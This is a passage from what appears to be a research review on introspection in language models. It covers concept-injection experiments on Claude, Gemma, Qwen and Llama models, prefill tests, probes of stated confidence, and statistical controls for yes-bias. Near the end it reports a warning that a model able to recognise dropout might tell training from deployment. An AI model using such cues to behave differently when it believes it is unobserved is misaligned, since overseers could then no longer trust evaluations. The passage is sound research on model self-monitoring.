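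The simplest explanation is that the model has the information but does not report all of it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this for Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions. Activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. Neither measure added much information beyond the activations, and the two seemed to reflect partly different portions of what the activations contained. The stated numbers are also coarse. Cacioli cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

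But a probe can be accurate without detecting anything the model could report. Researchers train it on many examples labelled right or wrong, so it learns the model's track record, which may not have been available to the model. The probe may then rely on signs of difficulty that are equally visible in the question. Ashuach and colleagues found that names and nouns alone accounted for much of the predictive power on factual questions.

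The information may also be present without affecting the report. Kumaran and colleagues used a probe to read both correctness and confidence from positions where their interventions had no effect on the rating. The model apparently did not use the information at those positions to produce its rating.

For some errors, there may be no internal signal to report. Ashuach and colleagues cite evidence that when a model retrieves a false fact, its activations can be indistinguishable from those behind a correct answer. If a model has firmly learned the wrong date for a premiere, retrieval goes smoothly, and high confidence accurately reports that even though the date is wrong.

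Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model and an outside observer the same labelled record as the probe. If the observer then performs as well as the probe, the probe was probably reading the difficulty of the questions. If only the model does, it had private information that it had not learned to express. If neither does, researchers could next change the probed activation within its natural range, as Che and Li did, and check whether the stated confidence shifts.

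## Changing an internal state and asking the model about it

Stated confidence is hard to interpret because the text contains many clues to the right answer. Concept injection avoids this problem by changing a model's activations without changing the text. A report that tracks the change must therefore draw on the internal state, and the researchers know the right answer.

Lindsey used this method on nine Claude models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.1.

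### Building the vector and asking the question

To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its residual stream at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the same recording over 100 other words:

**v**(bread) = **h**("Tell me about bread") − average of **h**("Tell me about {word}").

The subtraction removes what the requests share and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. At that position the model is about to talk about bread, so the vector may also include something like a plan to do so.

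To inject the concept, the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) writes this as

**h** ← **h** + α**v**,

where α is the strength. Suppose the vectors held two numbers, **v** was (3, −2) and the residual stream at some position was (10, 20). An injection at strength 2 would change the stream to (16, 16), and the later layers would carry on from there.

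The same strength can mean different things at different layers. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the raw concept vectors become about twenty times longer between layers 21 and 41, as Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found. They therefore shrink each vector to length 1 and scale it by the length of the activation it joins:

**h** ← **h** + α‖**h**‖**v**.

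An α of 0.2 then adds a vector one-fifth as long as the original activation. If the two are at right angles, the activation's length grows by only 2%, so a simple check for long vectors would have to be very sensitive to detect the change.

In Lindsey's prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if the model does, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

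### Why the "yes" has to come first

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before using the concept word or anything closely related.

This last rule matters because adding a concept vector pushes a model to talk about the concept. The model can then infer from the out-of-place word in its own reply that something was injected, as any reader could. In one trial with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, compared its mental state to its "typical amphitheaters", stopped, and then said that it did detect an injected thought. The grading rules count this as a failure. When a reply begins with "yes", no strange word comes before the answer, so the model could not have inferred the answer from one.

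Naming the concept afterwards is less impressive, since the injection is still pushing the model towards the word.

A model might also say "yes" because that is the easiest way to start talking about bread. Lindsey tested this by adding an instruction for the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then have said "no" and still talked about bread, but Opus 4.1 succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, about as often as before.

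### How often Claude models succeeded

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The other models did worse, and their performance had no clear relation to their general ability.

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a 20% success rate is about 10 successes. The true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. Choosing the best of many combinations also tends to inflate the result. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues checked for this in their own experiment, where the success rate was 38% on the 50 concepts they had used to choose the settings and 33% on 100 new ones. With a similar drop, Opus 4.1's success rate would be low but still hard to explain by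 chance when there are no false alarms.

The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected a concept at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned it without recognising an injected thought. Each vector came from the layer where it was injected, so the result depends on both how well that layer represents concepts and what the remaining layers can do with them.

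The direction of the vector also mattered. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, which is four times the strength that worked well for real concepts. Even then, it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, it detected reversed concept vectors about as often as ordinary ones. The words it reported for random and reversed vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. Among real concepts, it did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success in every category, including countries and famous people.

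An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often. High-strength injections made it incoherent, but injections at strength 2, the strength used in the main experiment, did not.

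Base models, which have had no post-training, often claimed to detect injections that had not happened. None named the injected concept more often than it raised a false alarm. Lindsey also tested versions of the Claude models whose post-training discouraged refusals. Some of these raised many false alarms. Others did better than the production versions, probably because some older production models tend not to engage in introspective exercises.

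### What failure looked like

Opus 4.1 failed in about four out of five trials. At low strengths, it usually reported nothing unusual. But it also missed some concepts at strengths where it noticed others, so a weak signal cannot be the only reason for the failures.

Some of the model's denials still showed the influence of the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 said that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. At high strengths, the concept dominated the replies. After an injection of "dust", the model remarked on a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and after an injection of "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Stronger injections often led to garbled text.

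Even successful replies contain claims that nobody has verified. Opus 4.1 described an injected "all caps" vector as overly intense and as standing out unnaturally. The experiment supports only the claims that the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly. The prompt's references to thoughts and minds may well have suggested the rest.

Opus 4.1 also did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey asked just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers seemed to refer to the injected concept.

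### Telling a thought from the text

Lindsey's vectors come from a model reading about bread, so an injection might just make the model hallucinate text about bread. He tested this by giving a model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injecting an unrelated concept only at that sentence's tokens.

In one conversation, he asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence. A judge model then picked the closest match to the answer from ten words, including the injected one, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. In another conversation, he made the same injection and asked the model to repeat the sentence, which it had to do exactly, apart from capitalization. He ran both tests on 50 pairs of sentences and concepts, and a model succeeded on a pair only if it passed both.

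All the models did much better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injection had therefore not overwritten the sentence, and the models could use either the sentence or the concept, depending on the question. In Opus 4.1, the most effective layer was again about two-thirds of the way through.

Lindsey did not find this very surprising, since middle and late layers are known to hold more abstract information than the words themselves. Different attention heads could retrieve the words and the abstract information. The result may also be fragile, because removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models do much worse. The models were also never asked where the concept had come from, so a model that treated "bread" as an ordinary association with the sentence, like "time" for a sentence about a clock, would have passed.

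Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues directly tested whether models can identify the source of a concept, using six models that process images as well as text. They injected concepts at the start of the reply and throughout it. Each model had to name the main object in an image, say whether it detected an injected thought, and name the thought. With a plain grey image, Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. It raised only 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

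As a control, they left injected thoughts out of the prompt and had each model name the object and then give whatever word occurred to it first. With identical injections, Gemma answered with the exact concept word 3% of the time, compared with 31% when asked about thoughts, so a general tendency to say the word does not explain most of its successes. None of the other models clearly did better when asked about thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of injected trials but named the right concept in only about 3%.

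Gemma often confused the injected concept with the content of the image. It claimed to see the injected concept in the grey image in 23% of trials at a strength of 0.2, and in 51% at 0.4. When the image showed an unrelated object, its success rate fell from 35% to 3%, although it usually named the object correctly. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma also reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, giving associations such as "temptation" for an apple.

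Where the concept entered the model made a large difference. The researchers built another set of vectors from Gemma's activations on pictures and added them at the positions that represent the image. At layer 21, Gemma reported seeing the concept in nearly half of the trials and almost never reported an injection. When the researchers added random vectors at the image positions instead, Gemma reported an injection in up to 46% of trials. It could sometimes detect a disturbance at those positions, but it treated a meaningful change as part of the picture. When asked only to caption real photographs, it mentioned the injected object in up to 87% of captions.

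### Disowning a planted word

Some programs let a user write part of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey used this to test whether a model consults its earlier state without being told to introspect. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually said it was an accident.

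In other trials, he injected the concept of bread at the sentence's tokens, before the planted word. The text of the conversation was unchanged, but Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Sometimes it also made up a reason for having thought of bread, much as people in Johansson and colleagues' experiments explained choices they had never made.

A model could judge whether it meant to say "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. It would then disown the word with or without Lindsey's injection, because the sentence was the same in both cases. Or it could compare the word with its activations from before the reply, when it was predicting what to say. The injection changed those activations, so Lindsey concludes that the model relied on them at least in part.

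Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the model was not just accepting any planted word when its activations were disturbed. Injecting the right concept after the planted word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have the same effect either. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly under the injection. In Opus 4.1, injecting slightly over halfway through the layers had the largest effect, while injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had none, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one.

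Whether the model was remembering an intention is less clear. The altered sentence was still in the conversation when Lindsey asked the follow-up question, so the model could have arrived at "bread" by using the altered activations to work out afresh what it would say. Quoting a clean copy of the sentence, as in the earlier proposal about "Fuji" and "Everest", would help to separate these possibilities.

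G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) ran a follow-up with Llama-3.1-70B in which they changed the stored activations after the model had finished its answer. They asked the model to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone had prefilled those words. In five topic areas where the model reliably detected the prefill, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

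Swapping activations could also cause false alarms. When the model had chosen its own topic, swapping in activations from a request about a different topic made it wrongly report a prefill in all eight areas tested, at least for some timings of the swap. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the answer with the stored activations only when it is about to say whether the answer was prefilled.

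G. and Lindsey interpret these activations as a stored intention, but the activations also represent what the user asked for. A model that only checked whether its answer fitted the request would have been misled in the same way, because an answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis. The "bread" experiment avoids this problem because the user's request was the same with and without the injection.

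Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that the newer Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of planted answers that went against its stable preferences and none of its own answers. However, the researchers changed the text and not the activations, so anyone who knew those preferences could have seen the clues.

### A change the model has to remember

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continues while the model answers. *Latent Introspection* describes a stricter test, in which the experimenters stop the injection before they question the model.

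The experimenters used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. The conversation began with a fixed user message and a fixed, nearly empty reply. While the model processed this opening and stored activations for later attention, the experimenters added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector, so the injection could affect later output only through the stored activations. Next, they asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message and started its reply with "The answer is". They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes" rather than sampling replies.

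Initially, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so someone reading only the replies would have seen the model deny nearly every injection. The experimenters then added a document that explained how a transformer can use earlier activations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

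The document did not help every model. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

Llama's accuracy fell largely because the document led it to claim an injection in 97% of the trials without one.

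The question also affected accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy was 68% without a document when the experimenters asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and did not say what they had done. Its best result, 84%, came when they added meaningless filler text to this vaguer prompt. It did about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth, so it probably could not tell what kind of change they had made. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect injections.

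### A signal that fades before the answer

The experimenters also used a technique called the logit lens to look for the signal inside the model. It takes the model's final step, which produces word probabilities, and applies it to earlier layers to estimate which word the model would favour if it stopped there.

The injection ended at layer 42, but its effect on the probability of "yes" first appeared at about layer 48. Between layers 58 and 62, that probability approached 100% after an injection, and the gap between injected and control trials was widest. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The larger Qwen and Llama models also lost much of the signal near the end.

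Post-training may have taught models to deny having unusual abilities, or pretraining may have made claims of such abilities seem unlikely. The model may also default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. *Latent Introspection* suggests all three explanations but does not test them. High probabilities in a middle layer show that sampled replies can miss information that the model has computed. They are not an answer that the model has decided to withhold, since the later layers are part of how it reaches an answer.

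In another test, the experimenters injected one of nine concepts, and the model had to identify it by choosing a number from a list whose order changed between trials. If the injection only made the model more likely to output a word such as "love", that would not help it choose the right number.

The experimenters measured its success by mutual information, which is the amount that the model's choice reveals about the concept:

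I = Σᵢⱼ P(i, j) · log₂[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))],

where P(i, j) is how often the experimenters inject concept i and the model chooses concept j. A model that always chose "programming" would be right one time in nine but would score 0 bits, because its choice would reveal nothing. A perfect model would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Each bit is worth as much as a reliable answer to one yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half.

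At layer 62, near the end of the network, the score was 0.61 bits without the informative document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With the informative document, the model chose "programming" for 99.7% of injections of that concept, but it also chose it in 43% of all trials. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread". The information about which concept was injected faded in the last layers, as the "yes" signal did.

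Two controls suggest that the effect is not just a general disturbance. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. The probability also hardly changed for questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is a planet. But with some prompts, it changed by up to 25.8 points for questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection may therefore have a wider effect on answers the model is unsure of.

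The concept test also does not show that the model recognised an injection. Under some prompts, the model could not tell whether the experimenters had injected anything, even though there was plenty of information about which concept they had used. A representation of bread may survive in the stored activations, and later layers may use it to pick a number, without the model representing it as foreign.

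### Tests on other open models

Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat Lindsey's experiment on newer closed models. They have used open models instead, with widely varying results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* describes a large replication with 821 concepts on two open models. It excludes garbled or off-topic replies when calculating detection rates, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

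*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* tested whether models can identify the position of an injected concept. The experimenters injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or at none, and the model chose one of the ten labels or "none". Picking a position at random would be right in 10% of injected trials. Averaged over several sets of labels, Gemma-3-12B chose the right position in 66% of these trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 44%. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 88%, 89% and 63% of the time, respectively.

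In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered parts of the computation in eight open models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. The models had between 0.5 billion and 15 billion parameters. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their reports were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5007.

The method could have detected an ability to report such changes, because a model trained to report them passed the same test almost perfectly. The information was also present inside the untrained models. In the two models where Ferrara had adjusted the strength of the interventions most carefully, a linear probe could tell altered from unaltered runs with 96% and 75% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention (AUROC 0.647). This could be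 a faint sign of detection, or the intervention may have disrupted how the model produces confidence ratings.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the localisation experiment tested its models under favourable conditions. The experimenters chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, kept only the 300 concepts the model located most accurately in a first round, and told it which ten positions to consider. The final test used new text, so the results do not simply reflect tuning to particular sentences, but they describe performance on the concepts the models were best at locating. Ferrara's interventions covered several kinds of internal component, and the models had no list of places to check.

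The form of the question could also explain part of the difference. In experiments by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B's success rate fell from 35% to 0% when it had to say whether it detected a thought before naming the object in the image. They then added a vector that made it more inclined to answer "yes", and it named the right concept in 39% of trials, with one false alarm on 12 neutral images. The concept had been available, but Gemma had not reported it with the questions in that order.

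## What a correct detection does and does not show

A report that tracks an injection must depend on the model's internal state, but it is less clear what the model detected. An injection can weaken the model's preference for answering "no", draw attention to the altered words, or put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Any of these could lead to a correct answer, and they imply different kinds of access, or no access.

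### Scoring a model that always says yes

A model that always reports a change will catch every injection. The d′ that psychologists use for the detection of faint tones corrects for this by combining the hit rate H with the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that reports a change in 90% of all runs, altered or not, scores 1.28 − 1.28 = 0. A model with a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2% scores −0.52 + 2.05, or about 1.5, although it detects far fewer injections. A rate of 100% has no finite position on the curve, so researchers adjust it, for example by counting 100 out of 100 as 99.5. A model that reports a change in every run then scores 2.58 − 2.58 = 0, and a model that makes no errors scores about 5.15.

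Of the eight open models Ferrara tested, Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change, while Mistral-7B reported one in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of unaltered ones. Mistral's d′ was 0.37 on 74 matched pairs of runs, which could be mistaken for weak detection, but only 0.022 on 3,646 pairs.

d′ corrects only for a bias toward answering "yes" that is present with or without an injection. If the injection itself makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, the model will have many hits, few false alarms and a high d′ without detecting anything.

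### Losing confidence in "no"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, researchers injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought in that sentence. They measured the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", which was −3.96 without an injection, so the model favoured "NO" by default. After they corrected for this preference, the model appeared to detect the strongest injections at the first layer with 97% accuracy. The average shift was only 3.19 points, so without the correction the model would still have favoured "NO" on average.

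They then repeated the injections while asking factual questions whose correct answer is no, as Lindsey had. The shift towards "YES" was 3.22 points. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 points on average. In this model, a shift towards "YES" is therefore not evidence of detection.

A forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, made the same comparison in 14 open models. The average difference between the two shifts was again close to zero, but individual models varied a lot. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the answer to the detection question shifted 4.14 points more towards "yes" than the answers to the factual questions did. In a Qwen model with 32 billion, it shifted 2.83 points less.

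The post also reports tests with questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round. In several models, injections made "yes" less likely. Overall, the stronger a model's preference for either answer, the more an injection weakened it. A model that strongly prefers "no" when asked about an injection would then move towards "yes" just because the injection weakened that preference. This explanation doesn't fit every model. When the question was "Was this a control trial?", injections made Qwen-14B more likely to answer "yes".

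Lindsey's check for a general "yes" bias counted how often models answered "yes" to unrelated questions, and the post argues that this could miss a shift toward "yes". If "no" leads by 1 logit, a shift of 3 logits toward "yes" raises the probability of "yes" from 27% to 88%. If "no" leads by 10 logits, the same shift raises it from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice by counting answers.

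*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* gives good evidence that a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the detections in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Besides counting answers, the experimenters used the logit lens to measure how likely "yes" was relative to "no" in the middle layers. For questions whose answer was obviously no, injections mostly left this ratio unchanged or lowered it. For the question about injected thoughts, they often raised it by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even in runs where the model went on to deny an injection. A general bias would not produce this difference between the questions.

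A bias tied to the wording of the experiment might explain some correct detections. The experimenters told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an unrelated concept. At one layer and strength where injection detection worked well, Qwen said it could feel hands 29% of the time. In the same condition, it agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen detected injected thoughts more often, at 30–60% in these layers, but the wording may account for a fair part of that rate.

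The experimenters also showed each model a transcript of another model and asked whether somebody had injected a thought into that other model. Injections at many layers made the models say yes about as often as when they were asked about themselves. The experimenters treat this as bias, since the models had no evidence about the other model. But a model might instead have detected a disturbance in its own processing and attributed it to the other model.

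An earlier version of the study treated the layers where models said yes more often about themselves than about another model as evidence of direct access. The researchers later lost confidence in this because the transcript version, which asked about another model, was much longer. When they wrote an equally long question about the model itself, its detection rate at those layers fell too. A shorter question about another model gave much higher rates than the long one, though they were often still below the rates for the model itself.

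### Asking where instead of whether

To keep a bias towards "yes" from helping the model, *Detecting the Disturbance* listed ten short sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. Each sentence was the target in turn, so a preference for a particular number could not raise the score. Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in up to 88% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, the model picked the stronger one in up to 83% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

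Both abilities depended on an early injection. Llama, which has 32 layers, located sentences best when the injection was at layer 2, and did no better than chance when it was at layer 11 or later. In a test with five sentences, after an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention most to the altered sentence. The correct answer then formed gradually. The logit lens showed it in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. This suggests that late injections fail because they leave few layers for these steps.

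If the altered sentence attracts so much attention, a model might name it regardless of the question. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They applied random disturbances that represent no concept to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Dropout sets some numbers in a vector to zero at random and scales up the rest, so at a rate of 50%, (2, −1, 4, 3) might become (4, 0, 8, 0). Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number.

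The researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked which it was. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. The researchers then repeated the disturbance but asked a simple question about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always named the disturbed sentence would be right half the time, but each model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of the content questions correctly. This also shows that the models could still read the disturbed sentence. For most models, further tests ruled out that they were simply choosing the less probable sentence.

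Most of these models could also detect a disturbance when given only one sentence. They reported a disturbance in at most 12.6% of undisturbed trials. At the upper end of the usable range, most reported a disturbance in at least 66% of trials with dropout and at least 96% of trials with noise. The researchers say that their controls rule out a general push towards "yes". Olmo3.1-32B rarely said yes, which the researchers traced to a stage of post-training that made it more reluctant to say yes when uncertain but did not reduce its sensitivity to the disturbances.

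### Noticing a change without identifying it

Random noise has no content to name, so these models must have responded to something other than content. The same may be true when researchers inject a concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* proposes that models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. On this account, they guess correctly because the injection pushes them to say the word.

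The experimenters injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of its coherent replies at any layer. Neither reported an injection in the control runs, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

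When Qwen misidentified the injected concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Qwen's errors may just reflect a general bias towards the word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word. Llama gives it only 0.01% for the same request, so such a bias doesn't explain Llama's errors. Qwen's other wrong answers also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

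The study argues that a model with partial access to the concept would make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". This argument is weaker than it looks because the grader was told to be very lenient and counted related words as correct, so the remaining wrong guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated. Better evidence against partial access is that so few guesses passed even this lenient test.

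Other experiments separated detection from naming. In one, the experimenters replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's correct naming rate by up to 18 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11. Naming rose more than detection at every layer. The out-of-place word alone caused no false alarms.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen replied. Its detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. This suggests that continued injection had been supplying the word. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after an average of 43 words at one of the layers tested, compared with about 12 words for wrong guesses.

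*Introspection or entropy?* tested the same idea without asking models to name the injected concept. Each model was asked whether it detected an injected thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", while the concept injected was either that word or a very different one, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the word in the question.

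Some evidence counts against this proposal. For injections at layers 20 to 40, Qwen mentioned the right concept about as often whether or not the injection continued into its reply. Information about the concept must have survived in the stored activations, as it did in *Latent Introspection*. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* replies that this information may survive without being available to the process that detects the injection. That is possible, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because any correct naming of the concept could then come from some other process.

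A model that cannot name a concept may still distinguish kinds of disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues applied either dropout or noise to models and asked them which it was. Without any examples, two Qwen models became more accurate as the disturbances grew stronger. This also happened with the labels "masking" and "jitter", but with none of 50 unrelated pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". The other models did poorly without examples, though most could learn the difference from labelled ones. Developers sometimes use dropout in training and switch it off afterwards, so the researchers warn that a model that recognises dropout might be able to tell training from deployment.

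### Confusing an injection with a prompt

In most injection experiments, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials with an unusual prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to mention that concept in every response.

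When the only options were an injected thought or no injected thought, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt, and no ordinary control trials. The 48.5% figure is less damaging than it looks because the model had no better option. A prompt that a researcher has filled with demands to think about sushi could reasonably be described as injecting a thought.

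Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. With one of their two wordings, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added the obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, the model usually reported that something had happened, but it was almost equally likely to attribute this to the prompt or to the injection. Qwen3-32B could detect injections when given two options but mostly answered "nothing" when given three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success with two options may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity and is not evidence that they track changes to their activations in particular.

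The table offers weak evidence that Llama can tell an injection from an obsessive prompt. When it reported some kind of manipulation, it chose "injection" in 52% of cases after a real injection and in 38% after an obsessive prompt. The results varied widely between concepts, so this difference may not mean much.

A more serious limitation is that Llama answered "nothing" to more than half of the obsessive prompts, although it could have identified the manipulation without self-monitoring, just by reading the text. Some of its failure therefore probably comes from not understanding the task. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a real monitor could represent the content of a state but not its source. People can similarly remember a fact but not who told them.

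### Traces in untrained networks

Finding the altered sentence may also require less than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how easy it is to extract which sentence was altered, using versions of OLMo 3 32B saved at different points in its training. They added a vector to the model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences, and the model had to give that sentence's number. A linear probe did the same task from the model's activations at the position where the model would answer. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

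After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a very early stage, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. So the information was available almost from the start, and the model later learned to use it in its answer, without any post-training. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none.

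The probe reached 37.2% before training began. An untrained network has random weights, but its attention still mixes earlier vectors into later ones, so a large change at one sentence also changes the vectors after it. Rubin and colleagues confirmed this in three other random networks that were given only the list of sentences, with no question or mention of an alteration. After a very strong injection, a probe found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later.

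They conclude that a model can succeed at this task without any general ability to inspect its own computation. They do not claim to rule out introspection, and they did not test whether the model uses the same information as the probe.

A model can have access to a trace even if the trace is easy to find, since any monitor needs a signal. How easy it is to find matters more for what people infer from a correct detection. A model's reasons for a decision may leave no such obvious trace, so a model that can locate an injection may still be unable to report those reasons.

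The size of the injection is another reason for caution. Rubin and colleagues added a vector four times as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√17, or about 0.24, with the original activation. The model might then find the altered sentence because it can no longer read that sentence properly. Fornasiere and colleagues guarded against this with their questions about content, but it remains a possible explanation for Rubin and colleagues' result.

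### Why some tests find nothing

Ferrara's models, which had up to 15 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5007. The test was large enough to show that the true AUROC was very unlikely to be more than 0.15 percentage points above chance, which is too little to be useful in practice.

The information was still present inside the models. The linear probes identified altered runs at the altered layer and did even better in later layers, where a report would have to form, with no mistakes there on 48 test examples. The copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara trained to report such changes detected all 100 in a new test and had no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs (d′ = 5.15). The test used new random directions, but the same kind of change at the same layer as in training.

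The original Qwen2.5-7B always denied that a change had been made, but its average confidence in that denial was 62% after a change and 86% otherwise. Its confidence therefore detected changes with an AUROC of 0.647. If interventions weaken a model's preferences in general, they would lower its confidence in any answer. A useful control would be to ask how confident it is about something unrelated, such as the capital of France.

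Other researchers had more success, and the contrast is easiest to see with one model. Several of them tested Llama-3.1-8B:

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting the Disturbance* | Added a concept vector at layer 2 | Which of ten sentences? | Up to 88% correct (guessing: 10%) |
| *Detecting the Disturbance* | Added a concept vector at one of eight layers | Did you detect a thought? | Same shift as for factual questions |
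| Fornasiere and colleagues | Applied dropout or noise at every layer | Which of two sentences? | About 80% correct or better (guessing: 50%) |
| Singh and colleagues | Added a concept vector at layer 2 | Injected thought or not? | 36% hits, 20% false alarms |
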